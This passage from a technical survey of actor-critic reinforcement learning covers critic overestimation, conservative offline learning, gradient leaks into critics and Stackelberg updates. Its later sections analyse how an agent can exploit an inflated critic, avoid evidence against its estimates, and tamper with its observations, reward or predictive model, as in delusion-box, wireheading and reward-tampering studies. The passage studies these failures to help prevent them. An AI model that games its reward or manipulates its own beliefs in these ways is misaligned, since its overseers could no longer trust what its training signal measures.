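| Medium-expert | −43.20 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.93 |

Taking the minimum helps little when the critics share the same errors. CQL underestimates the value on all three datasets, as intended.

On the medium dataset, CQL scored 58.0, compared with 29.0 for simple imitation and 0.8 for soft actor-critic. On a mixture of random and expert data, CQL scored 110.5, imitation 10.1 and soft actor-critic 5.6. Imitation scored 109.0 when trained only on expert data. CQL's advantage was much smaller on datasets from a single policy, and on some of them another method did slightly better.

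The penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, regardless of how good it is. If only a tenth of the data comes from an expert, an actor that copies the expert receives a large penalty. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the proportion of random data rose.

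### Learning from another agent's experience

Ostrovski and colleagues investigated why an agent can learn poorly from data that another agent collected and learned well from. Their experiment follows a 1963 study by Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same things but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

In the reinforcement learning version, an active agent plays Atari games and a passive agent learns from the active agent's experience. Both use Double DQN and train on the same examples in the same order, differing only in their starting parameters. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew as training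 continued.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping was responsible by training the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but most of the gap in performance remained. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but isn't its basic cause.

A further experiment began with two identical copies of a trained agent. The first stopped learning and continued to play, while the second learned from the first's data. The second copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Its performance also collapsed when it learned only to predict the returns the first copy received, without bootstrapping.

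Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data on actions the playing agent rarely takes. The critic's estimates for those actions can drift while its estimates for the usual ones stay accurate, and one falsely high estimate is enough to change the agent's choice. For example, if each of 17 alternatives had an independent 2% chance of being falsely rated above the best action, the agent would choose wrongly in about 29% of states.

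Training for longer on the same data made the passive agent worse. A larger store of past experience helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the decline. Data from the passive agent's own play helped much more. When it made up 10–20% of the training examples, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. An agent's own play includes the actions it wrongly prefers, which may be missing from another agent's experience.

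### Resuming interaction after offline training

These results suggest that an agent trained offline could correct many of its errors with a moderate amount of its own experience. But the agents in that experiment generated their own data throughout training, whereas an agent trained offline starts collecting its own data with a critic that may already be badly wrong.

A conservative critic instead gives low estimates to actions that are rare in the data, and correcting underestimates requires exploration. Keeping the penalty during online learning also slows the correction. Suppose a new action proves excellent and the actor now always chooses it, but it makes up only 5% of the combined old and new data. By the formula above, the penalty still lowers its estimate by 19α.

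Even fully online agents vary in how much new experience they get for each update. Nauman and colleagues tested soft actor-critic with 2 and 16 updates per environment step. With 16 updates, periodically resetting the networks was the most reliable remedy they tried across their two benchmarks. Resetting the networks removes errors built up in their parameters, so the critic can relearn from all the data collected so far.

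### When the experience is imagined

When the actor trains on rollouts from a world model, errors in the model and the critic can combine.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 3 or try to squeeze through a gap. The attempt has a 0.2 probability of success. Success leads to a state worth 8 and failure is worth 0, so the attempt is worth 1.6. The model overestimates the probability of success at 0.3, and the critic overestimates the value of the state beyond the gap at 12.

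| Model's probability of success | Critic's estimate beyond the gap | Predicted value of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 8 (correct) | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 8 (correct) | 2.4 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 12 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3.6 |

Together, the two errors make the gap look better than the safe route, though neither would do so alone. An actor that tries many plans in imagination tends to find such combinations because it favours the plans with the highest predicted value.

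Training on more imagined rollouts does not correct the model's error. The critic only learns to match the model's prediction that the robot will get through 30% of the time. Longer rollouts are more likely to include an error. If 5% of predicted steps are impossible in reality, fewer than half of 15-step rollouts contain only possible steps.

Real attempts can correct the model because each one shows whether the robot got through. Kumar, Gupta and Levine argue that learned models therefore benefit from corrective feedback in a way that bootstrapped critics often do not. When an actor exploits a model's error, carrying out the plan takes the agent to where it can collect evidence of that error.

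An agent trained offline never receives that evidence. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup note that some model-based methods steer the policy towards regions where the model is more certain. This works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues report that uncertainty-based methods for critics had generally not performed well offline, because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates.

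### Can an actor avoid the evidence?

An actor can avoid evidence against an inflated estimate even if its objective doesn't reward doing so. Suppose an agent stands in front of a closed box. Opening it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while waiting gives no reward. The critic estimates the value of this state at 10, and γ is 0.9.

Opening the box produces a TD error of 2 − 10 = −8, while waiting produces one of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The actor's update therefore favours waiting, although opening the box would correct the estimate much faster.

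Waiting still provides some evidence. With a step size of 0.1, each wait lowers the estimate by 1%. After about 150 waits, the estimate falls below 2.22, and opening the box then scores higher than waiting. With γ = 0.99, this takes about 1,600 waits. With γ = 1, waiting produces no TD error, so the estimate never changes.

The slow correction is a side effect of how the agent collects data. The actor's update compares a reward of 2 with a discounted estimate of 9 and doesn't include how opening the box would change the critic's later estimates. The actor would have an incentive to avoid the evidence only if its objective included estimates that the critic makes after learning from its actions. Opening the box in 20 episodes would lower the estimate to 2.97, while waiting 20 times would leave it at 8.18, so an objective that rewarded a high final estimate would favour waiting.

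### How an outer loop can create the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study how a learning system's behaviour may come to change its own future inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the system would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. Otherwise, the incentive is hidden. A system may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

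In one test, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 but raised the next one by 1. With γ = 0, the agent is supposed to consider only the current reward, so it should defect, and agents trained with ordinary REINFORCE did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains several agents in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best, and varies their learning rates. With this loop, many agents learned to cooperate, although each still trained with γ = 0. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and when the outer loop intervened more often.

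A second outer loop used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, which is the clearest evidence that the longer period created the incentive.

The behaviour can also appear without such an objective. With population-based training, some agents cooperated even when the outer loop intervened after every step. In three of five runs of Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, the agent continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. The agent usually repeats its previous action, so its estimate for each action mostly reflects rewards received when the previous action was the same. Defecting may then no longer have the higher estimate.

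The reasoning of Krueger and colleagues, who did not study critics, also applies here if developers use an outer loop to select actors. In the box example, selecting by the critic's final estimate would favour agents that wait, even though they earn nothing, while selecting by actual reward would favour agents that open the box, which earn 40 over 20 episodes.

One remedy they tested, context swapping, rotates learners between copies of the environment, so the benefits of one learner's influence go to another. It greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. A similar approach for critics would score each actor with a critic trained on another actor's data. An actor could no longer protect its own score by avoiding evidence, but the results on passive learning suggest that its critic would often be wrong about the actions the actor prefers.

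## What if the actor's objective can change the critic itself?

An actor can preserve an inflated value estimate by avoiding evidence against it, but every update the critic receives still moves it towards its target. If the actor's training signal reaches the critic's parameters, however, training also pushes the critic's estimates upwards, so they can stay too high even for actions the agent takes all the time.

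### Updating the critic with the actor's loss

In DDPG, each actor update is meant to raise the critic's estimate, Q̂(s,π(s)). This estimate depends on the actor's parameters, which determine the action, and the critic's parameters, which determine the value assigned to that action. Deep-learning software can compute gradients for both sets of parameters. If a programmer mistakenly lets the actor's loss update both sets, the estimate can rise without any change in the actor's behaviour.

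A short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose the correct value of an action is Q, and the critic minimises half its squared error. The actor's loss adds the estimate with a minus sign and a weight λ (unrelated to the λ in GAE):

½(Q̂ − Q)² − λQ̂

The slope of this loss with respect to Q̂ is Q̂ − Q − λ, which is zero when

Q̂ = Q + λ

The critic therefore settles at the true value plus λ. With λ = 0.5, an action worth 3 receives an estimate of 3.5.

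Bootstrapping makes the error much larger. The critic now settles λ above its target, r + γQ̂(s′,a′), and the target already contains the next estimate's excess. In a task that never ends, where every estimate has the same excess B,

B = λ + γB, so B = λ/(1 − γ)

With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, every estimate is 50 too high, which is half the largest possible value if no reward exceeds 1. The average TD error settles at −0.5 instead of zero, and the discounted sum of these errors accounts for the full excess of 50, as follows from the identity for the gap between score and return.

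The result assumes that training treats the target as fixed. Wen and colleagues note that critics are usually trained this way because the full gradient of the squared residual requires two independent samples of the next state. With the full gradient, an action that always leads back to the same choice would have an excess of λ/(1 − γ)², or 5,000.

The same mistake has a different effect in PPO, whose actor maximises an advantage estimate multiplied by a probability ratio. With a one-step advantage, r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), the leak would raise V̂(s′) and lower V̂(s). These effects nearly cancel for a state in the middle of an episode, so the main distortion is at the start and at any artificial cut-off.

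### When inflation changes the actor's choices

Adding 50 to every estimate does no harm by itself, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

But the leak has the same effect as an extra reward of λ at every step, and in a task that can end, longer episodes collect more of it. An estimate n steps from the end has an excess of

λ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

Suppose the agent in the corridor can wait, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The critic now assigns a value of 1.5 to leaving the second cell, 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85 to waiting once and then leaving, and 5 to waiting forever, so an actor that follows these estimates never collects the reward of 1.

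Inflation can also differ between actions in the same state. The actor's loss raises estimates for the actions the actor chooses, while the critic's loss corrects estimates for the actions in its data. If the critic stores its estimates in a table, the combined loss is lowest at

Q̂(s,a) = y + λπ(a)/d(a)

where y is the target, π(a) is the actor's probability of choosing the action, and d(a) is the action's share of the data. This is close to the CQL penalty with its sign reversed. If the actor chooses an action 90% of the time but only 10% of the data contain it, the action gains 9λ, while the alternative gains about 0.11λ. The actor's current preference therefore makes its preferred action look better, which strengthens the preference. If the data don't contain the action at all, nothing in the loss limits its estimate.

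### How standard code separates the updates

Programmers usually prevent this error by giving the actor and the critic separate optimisers, the routines that change a network's parameters. The actor's optimiser can change only the actor's parameters. In DDPG, the gradient still has to pass through the critic, because the actor needs the slope of the estimate with respect to the action. Blocking the gradient at the critic's output would leave the actor with no training signal.

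Leftover gradients can undo this separation. Some widely used software adds each new gradient to the stored one until the program clears it. If the actor's update leaves a gradient stored for the critic's parameters and the program doesn't clear it, the critic's optimiser will apply it at its next update.

A stop-gradient is an instruction that keeps a training objective from changing a given part of the network by treating a computed number as a constant. In algorithms that use the ∇log π rule, programmers apply it to the advantage estimate, so the actor's update can change the probability of an action but not the estimate of how good it was. They also apply it to the critic's target. It can also keep the actor's loss from changing the predictive model that produces its belief states.

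### Layers that serve both the actor and the critic

Using separate optimisers doesn't fully separate the actor's updates from the critic's if the two share part of their network. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, a shared trunk often processes the observation, and two smaller "heads" produce the action probabilities and the value estimate. This saves computation, but an actor update that changes the trunk also changes the critic.

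The severity of this problem depends on the actor's loss. In soft actor-critic, the loss includes the critic's estimate, which depends on the trunk's output z. If the gradient can reach the trunk, the actor's update can raise the estimate by changing z, even if the critic's head stays fixed. The effect resembles the inflation from a direct leak.

In PPO with a stop-gradient on the advantage, the actor's loss doesn't directly reward a higher value estimate, but it can still shift the estimate if the actor and critic share layers. Suppose the shared layers output a feature z = 1.5, and the critic's head computes V̂ = 2z. If the actor's update changes z to 1.6 to make a useful action more likely, the estimate rises from 3 to 3.2, although the state's value may not have changed by that amount. Another update might lower it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the critic may become inaccurate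 and destabilise training if the actor's loss dominates the shared layers, and that the layers may become poorly suited to improving the policy if the critic's loss dominates.

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, found such instability when they trained soft actor-critic on camera images. Learning from images was much harder than from direct measurements of the robot's body. On a walking task, the agent scored 33 with images and 974 with measurements. They therefore added an encoder that compressed each image, and trained it to keep enough information to reconstruct the image.

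"Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images" first tests an agent whose encoder receives no gradients from the actor or the critic. Updating the encoder more often improved performance, but not to the level of an agent with direct measurements. Letting both gradients into the encoder made training unstable and reduced performance. The paper attributes the instability to randomness in the encoder and to the actor's gradient, which keeps changing as the policy changes. The final method, SAC+AE, blocks the actor's gradient from the encoder but lets the critic's through.

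This is evidence that an actor's gradient can destabilise shared layers, though Yarats and colleagues did not identify inflated value estimates as the cause. *CCLF* (2022) also detaches its shared image-processing layers during the actor's update, so the actor's loss cannot change the features the actor uses.

### Do separate networks work better?

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an example of why the actor and the critic may need different features. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To choose correctly, the actor only needs features that indicate whether the current part is defective. The critic also needs the number of parts remaining, which determines how much reward is still to come. A small shared network may not be able to represent both kinds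 of information.

Two algorithms from 2021, Cobbe and colleagues' Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) and Raileanu and Fergus's IDAAC, use separate networks for the actor and critic. According to Garcin and colleagues, both groups found that separate networks needed less experience and generalised better to new situations than a shared network.

PPG alternates between two phases. The first runs several rounds of ordinary PPO updates. The second trains the critic further on all the data from those rounds and also trains the actor's network to predict values, with a penalty that limits how much this changes the policy. PPG also has a single-network version, in which a stop-gradient keeps the critic's loss out of the shared layers during the first phase so that it doesn't interfere with the actor. The actor's loss still reaches those layers, so training the actor can shift the value estimate.

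IDAAC instead trains the actor's network to predict advantages. A state's value can depend heavily on the particular game level, so predicting it can encourage the actor to memorise levels. When Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to the actor in other algorithms, performance did not noticeably change.

Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate networks in PPO, PPG and a variant of PPG on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games. They measured how much information each network's representation contained. The table shows how the separate networks in PPO differed from the shared one.

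| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent was playing | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The separate version also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so its advantage did not come simply from greater size.

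The separate actor's representation contained 37% more information about value, although the actor was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor extracted about the same fraction of the available value information as before, but its observations contained more of it. They conclude that the critic's effect on the actor's updates led the agent to collect data useful for the critic's task. This bias generally reduced performance.

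The critic can have this effect because PPO usually bootstraps from its estimates instead of using them only as a baseline. Using separate networks for the actor and critic stops the actor's loss from changing the critic's parameters, but the two still affect each other through the agent's experience.

### An actor that anticipates the critic's learning

An ordinary actor update treats the critic as fixed, although the critic will learn from the new behaviour. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) developed updates that account for this learning. It models training as a Stackelberg game, in which the actor, as leader, moves first and the critic, as follower, gives its best response.

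Let J(θ,w) be the actor's score when the actor has parameters θ and the critic has parameters w. The actor maximises

J(θ,w\*(θ))

where w\*(θ) are the parameters that minimise the critic's loss once the actor has chosen θ. The gradient has two parts:

∇J(θ,w\*(θ)) = ∇_θJ + (∂w\*/∂θ)ᵀ∇_wJ

The first part is the ordinary actor update. The second measures how the critic's best response changes with the actor's parameters and how that change affects the score. The actor therefore receives credit for changing the critic, which looks like an incentive to inflate the critic's estimates.

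Zheng and colleagues give a one-step example that shows why this can be harmless. The actor chooses a number θ and receives a reward of −θ²/5, so the best choice is 0. The critic estimates the reward as wθ, which is correct when w = −θ/5.

At θ = 0.5, the reward is −0.05 and an accurate critic has w = −0.1. With the critic held fixed, the estimate has a slope of −0.1, but the reward's true slope is −0.2. The slopes differ because the accurate value of w falls as θ increases, which lowers the estimate further. Including this change in w gives the correct slope of −0.2.

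After an accurate critic responds, the actor's score equals its true expected return, so the actor can raise the score through the critic only by earning more reward. In the example, ordinary updates circled the best solution before reaching it, while Stackelberg updates approached it more directly.

Wen and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with many steps. They assume the critic has a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and its loss weights each entry by how often the current policy visits that pair. Every state must also be a possible starting state, and the policy must give every action some probability. Under these conditions, the Stackelberg gradient exactly equals the true policy gradient, even if the critic treats its bootstrapped target as fixed.

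The theorem holds even if the current table entries are inaccurate, because the Stackelberg correction adds the change in the average residual that the ordinary update leaves out.

### When the critic is inaccurate

Not every critic has this protection against current errors. In the one-step example, the critic has a single parameter instead of a table. The next table gives the results of the Stackelberg formula at θ = 0.5 for three values of w. In all three cases, the true reward is −0.05 and its slope is −0.2.

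| Critic's parameter w | Estimated reward | Ordinary slope | Stackelberg slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (accurate) | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 (overestimates) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| −0.5 (underestimates) | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The Stackelberg update anticipates the critic's response, but this does not correct for critic error in every case. When the critic overestimates the reward, the Stackelberg update moves θ in the right direction, though with too steep a slope, while the ordinary update moves θ away from the best choice. When the critic underestimates the reward, the ordinary update is right and the Stackelberg update is wrong.

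A more serious problem arises when even the critic's best response is inaccurate. Suppose a critic can't distinguish a starting state from a later state, so it must give both the same estimate. From the starting state, the agent can either take a reward of 2 and end the episode, or take a penalty of 3 to reach the later state and receive a reward of 4 there. There is no discounting, and the critic fits the average return over the states the agent visits.

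| Choice at the start | True return from the start | Returns the critic must fit | Critic's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay 3, then collect 4 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |

An actor that maximises the critic's estimate after the critic updates will accept a penalty of 3, although this halves its true return. Visiting the later state raises the estimate it shares with the earlier state, and the actor receives credit for the increase. An ordinary one-step actor would take the reward instead, which is the better choice. With an estimate of 2, taking the reward gives a TD error of 2 − 2 = 0, while accepting the penalty gives −3 + 2 − 2 = −3. The incentive to exploit the critic in this example therefore comes entirely from anticipating its update.

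Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* that their Stackelberg method converges if the critic is linear, because such a critic has a unique best fit under their conditions. But that fit can still be wrong. The shared estimate in this example is a very simple linear critic.

Problems can also arise if the actor's objective uses the critic's estimate from before the critic has finished learning. In the earlier box example, waiting would score higher than opening the box if the objective used the estimate after 20 updates, but with the estimate from a fully adjusted critic, waiting would score 0 and opening would score 2.

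Some methods account for a limited number of future critic updates by differentiating through each one. Prakash and colleagues call this approach "unrolling" and note that it is unstable and takes a lot of memory. The box example suggests that unrolling too few updates could also favour behaviour that keeps an inflated estimate from falling.

### Stackelberg methods in practice

Zheng and colleagues tested Stackelberg versions of three algorithms (a basic actor-critic, DDPG and soft actor-critic) on simulated control tasks. With the actor as leader, these versions performed at least about as well as the originals and often better, though the gains were smaller for soft actor-critic. The Stackelberg version of the basic algorithm did best when the critic was updated several times for each actor update, which brought the critic's actual response closer to the one the actor's update accounted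 for.

Zheng and colleagues also tried making the critic the leader in DDPG and soft actor-critic, so that the critic's update accounts for how the actor will respond to its estimates. This version always performed worse than the one in which the actor led.

Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding the Stackelberg correction to soft actor-critic. A neural-network critic doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem, and estimating the correction from samples introduces another error. A batch of experience records which states the agent visited, but the program can't differentiate through it to find how a different policy would have changed those visits.

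Prakash and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of earlier methods to unstable calculations. To predict the critic's response, the actor's update has to divide by the curvature of the critic's loss. In a neural network, the loss is almost flat in many directions, so the division can turn small numerical errors into very large ones. Their method, BLPO, approximates the curvature from a random sample of its components and updates the critic several times for each actor step.

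In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, BLPO matched or outperformed PPO on every control task, with 15 training runs per task. It learned significantly better policies for two simulated walking and hopping robots, but took longer to run on simple tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anticipation, because BLPO also trains the critic more. The researchers report that, in separate tests, both anticipation and the extra critic training were necessary for the gains.

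These methods add a constant to the curvature to keep the calculation stable. Zheng and colleagues show that as this constant grows, the Stackelberg update approaches the ordinary one. The earlier experiments used a constant of 500, so their actors may have anticipated little of the critic's response. Prakash and colleagues used 50. The good returns suggest that exploiting the critic's response was not a major problem on these tasks, but standard benchmarks aren't designed to include states that the critic confuses.

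### Distinguishing the three routes

An actor can exploit its critic through its choice of inputs or its influence on the critic's data or parameters. All three can raise value estimates above measured returns. To tell them apart, developers can check whether the gap persists for actions the agent takes often and whether new experience reduces it.

| Route | What the actor changes | What must hold | How it shows in training curves | What stops it |
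|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing overestimated inputs | The actions and states on which the critic scores it | The critic's errors differ between the available choices | Estimates rise above returns as the actor improves its score; trying the actions usually narrows the gap | More accurate critics, network normalisation, pessimistic targets |
| Influencing the critic's data | Which experience the critic learns from | Evidence against the estimate is missing or rare | Error on the training data is low, but estimates stay above returns; relevant new experience narrows the gap | Exploration, the agent's own experience, conservative penalties for fixed datasets |
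| Influencing the critic's parameters | The critic's parameters, directly or through shared layers | The actor's gradient reaches them | With a direct leak in DDPG, estimates stay too high even for familiar actions, and the average TD error settles near −λ; with shared layers, estimates may shift either way | Separate optimisers, stop-gradients, separate or detached layers |

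## What does an agent pursue if its reward depends on its beliefs?

So far, the environment has supplied the reward, and only the critic's predictions of it could be wrong. In practice, a reward must be computed from something a machine can detect, such as a camera image. An agent rewarded for what its camera shows can sometimes earn more by changing the image than by doing the task. One proposed remedy is belief-based reward, computed from the agent's belief state instead of directly from its observations. The agent is then rewarded for what it infers about the world, so the question is whether it can earn more by inferring something false.

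### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an agent whose observations pass through a device they call the delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program d, and then sees

o = d(oₑ)

where oₑ is the observation that the environment sent. The box represents any means by which an agent might control its own input, from a picture taped over a camera to rewired hardware.

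If the observation includes the reward, the agent can set d to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At first, the agent may not know whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it would earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box then earns at least P per step on average. Working honestly earns at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

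P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, this means a probability above two-thirds, which the agent can reach by exploring.

Ring and Orseau apply the same reasoning to three other agents. An agent that recognises success from its observations programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that earns utility for predicting its observations makes them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn much about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. These are informal arguments about idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

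### Rewarding inferences instead of observations

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy based on how people judge their own situation. As he wrote, he could not see his dogs but believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about their welfare, not whether he could see them. A film can fill his view with invented events without changing his beliefs about the real world.

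Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h) · u(h,z)

Here h is the history of observations and actions, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden state. The actions matter because an agent that remembers programming the box can work out that the display carries no information about the room. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that the agent must recalculate the utility of its whole history at each step, because new evidence can change the model and therefore what the model implies about the past.

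One of his two examples has a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has to guess the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

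Hibbard explains this result by arguing that the agent needs accurate beliefs to maximise utility. But this depends on the agent having a use for the information. In the switch example, better information leads to better predictions. If the agent's utility depended only on the welfare of dogs it could not help, it would gain nothing by looking at them or by faking the view. Hibbard notes a similar exception for a fully predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so the proposal gives it no reason to keep them accurate.

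The proposal also requires the agent's learned model to represent what the designers care about, and to do so accurately. Designers can't know in advance which part of the model will represent, say, the health of a particular person. They have to supply a description and rely on the agent to find the matching part, which may not exist. On a web page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that an inaccurate model would cause much simpler failures than self-delusion, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

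### Can an agent expect to raise its own belief?

A result from probability theory shows when belief-based reward gives an agent a motive to choose flattering evidence. Let P(H) be the agent's credence in a statement H, the probability it assigns to H being true. Before the agent examines any evidence, it can work out how each possible result e would change this credence. The average of the new credences is

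Σₑ P(e) · P(H|e) = Σₑ P(H,e) = P(H)

A Bayesian agent, which updates its credences by the rules of probability, can expect a test to change its credence but can't expect the test to raise it on average. This is called conservation of expected evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief about the milk, but seeing the milk should.

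Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.5 that a room is clean and can use a test that is right 80% of the time. A favourable result raises the credence to 0.8 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average credence after the test is still 0.5. If the robot's reward equals its credence, its expected reward is the same whether or not it takes the test.

Other reward rules do create a motive. The table compares expected reward with and without the test for robots that start at credences of 0.5 and 0.9.

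| Reward | Credence 0.5, no test | Credence 0.5, test | Credence 0.9, no test | Credence 0.9, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credence itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 if the credence is above 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 for correctly guessing whether the room is clean | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the threshold at 0.75, each robot's reason for taking or avoiding the test is unrelated to cleaning the room. The doubtful robot should take it because an unfavourable result can't reduce its reward. The confident robot should avoid it because an unfavourable result would lower its credence to about 0.69, below the threshold.

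The doubtful robot can raise its expected threshold reward further by repeating the test. Suppose each test makes independent errors and the robot stops as soon as its credence reaches 0.8. It will reach 0.8 with probability 0.625, and otherwise its credence will sink towards zero. Its average credence is still 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, but its expected threshold reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.625.

The robot can still raise its expected credence by cleaning the room. A reward is linear in the belief state if it averages a fixed reward R(s) over the states the agent considers possible. For any action a, with b′ as the later belief state,

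E[Σₛ b′(s)R(s)] = Σₛ P(s|a)R(s)

The right-hand side is the reward the agent would expect if the program could read the true state. A planner with this kind of reward therefore makes the same choices as one rewarded for the state itself, as long as it uses the same probabilities to predict and to update its beliefs.

This is standard in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the agent can't see the state directly. In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues extended POMDPs to rewards that can depend on the belief state in other ways, for tasks in which the goal is to reduce uncertainty. For example, a robot that surveys a building should earn reward for becoming certain, whatever it finds. Rewarding language models for confidence in their own answers uses a similar signal, although the goal there is a correct answer.

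### When the updating is wrong

The agent calculates the average credence with its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the test always gives a favourable result, but the robot's model treats it as 80% reliable. The robot still expects an average credence of 0.5 after the test. In fact, the first test raises its credence to 0.8, the second to about 0.94 and the third to about 0.98.

A planner that relies on this model predicts no gain from the test, but an actor that learns by trial and error is trained on the rewards it receives. If its reward equals the credence, it receives 0.8 after a test and 0.5 without one, so training makes the test more likely. Conservation of expected evidence prevents this only if the actor's credences are accurate on average in the situations it reaches. A predictive model that also learned how often the test gives each result would eventually stop relying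 on the test.

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) acknowledge that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian and that neural networks update imperfectly. They study Bayesian agents partly because more intelligent agents have an incentive to reason in a more Bayesian way.

An agent can escape the limit by changing how it updates. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) considers a cleaning robot that loses reward when it sees dirt, and so has an incentive to close its eyes. If its reward depended on its beliefs instead, closing its eyes wouldn't help, because it would have no reason to conclude that the dirt had gone. But the robot might find and overwrite the belief in its memory, or replace its updating program with one that treats every observation as evidence of a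 clean room. Either change would be certain to raise its credence that the room is clean from 0.5 to 1.

Majha and colleagues leave open whether exact Bayesian updating would give an agent any opportunity or incentive to manipulate its beliefs. They simulated agents that interfered with their reward signal, reward function, observations and observation function, but not agents that manipulated their beliefs.

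Hibbard proves that his agent will not replace its own utility function, because it judges any change by its current utility function. He assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof doesn't establish what happens to the agent's predictive model. Hibbard argues that an agent can't use its existing model to judge in advance whether a new one is more accurate, so it has to compare the two on past experience.

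### Protecting the predictive model

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) asks when an agent has a motive to change its predictive model. It illustrates the original problem with a grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of that area, a patch of four tiles. By stepping on a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture stuck to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

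A belief-based reward can solve this if the belief state tracks the real diamonds. In this grid, tracking them helps the model predict observations. The agent sees clearly at first, and attempting to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes, so the real positions affect what the agent may see later. If fakes were permanent and covered everything, remembering the real diamonds would not improve the model's predictions.

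An agent's motive to change its predictive model depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose ten steps remain, and the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step after it comes to believe that a diamond is in the goal area. It could push a diamond there in four steps, or edit its model in one step so that the model always indicates success.

| How the agent scores a plan | Push the diamond | Edit the model |
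|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive from whichever model is then in place | 6 | 9 |
| By the current model, allowing for how the edit would change its later actions | 6 | 0 |
| By the current model, as if the edit would not change its later actions | 6 | 5 |

An agent that counts the reward it will receive should edit the model. An agent that judges the future with its current model gains nothing from making the model falsely indicate success. The edit would also stop the agent from pushing the diamond, because the edited model would already indicate success. If the agent accounts for this change in its behavior, it gives the edit a score of 0. If it ignores the change, it assumes that it will still push the diamond after the edit, so it expects to lose only one step.

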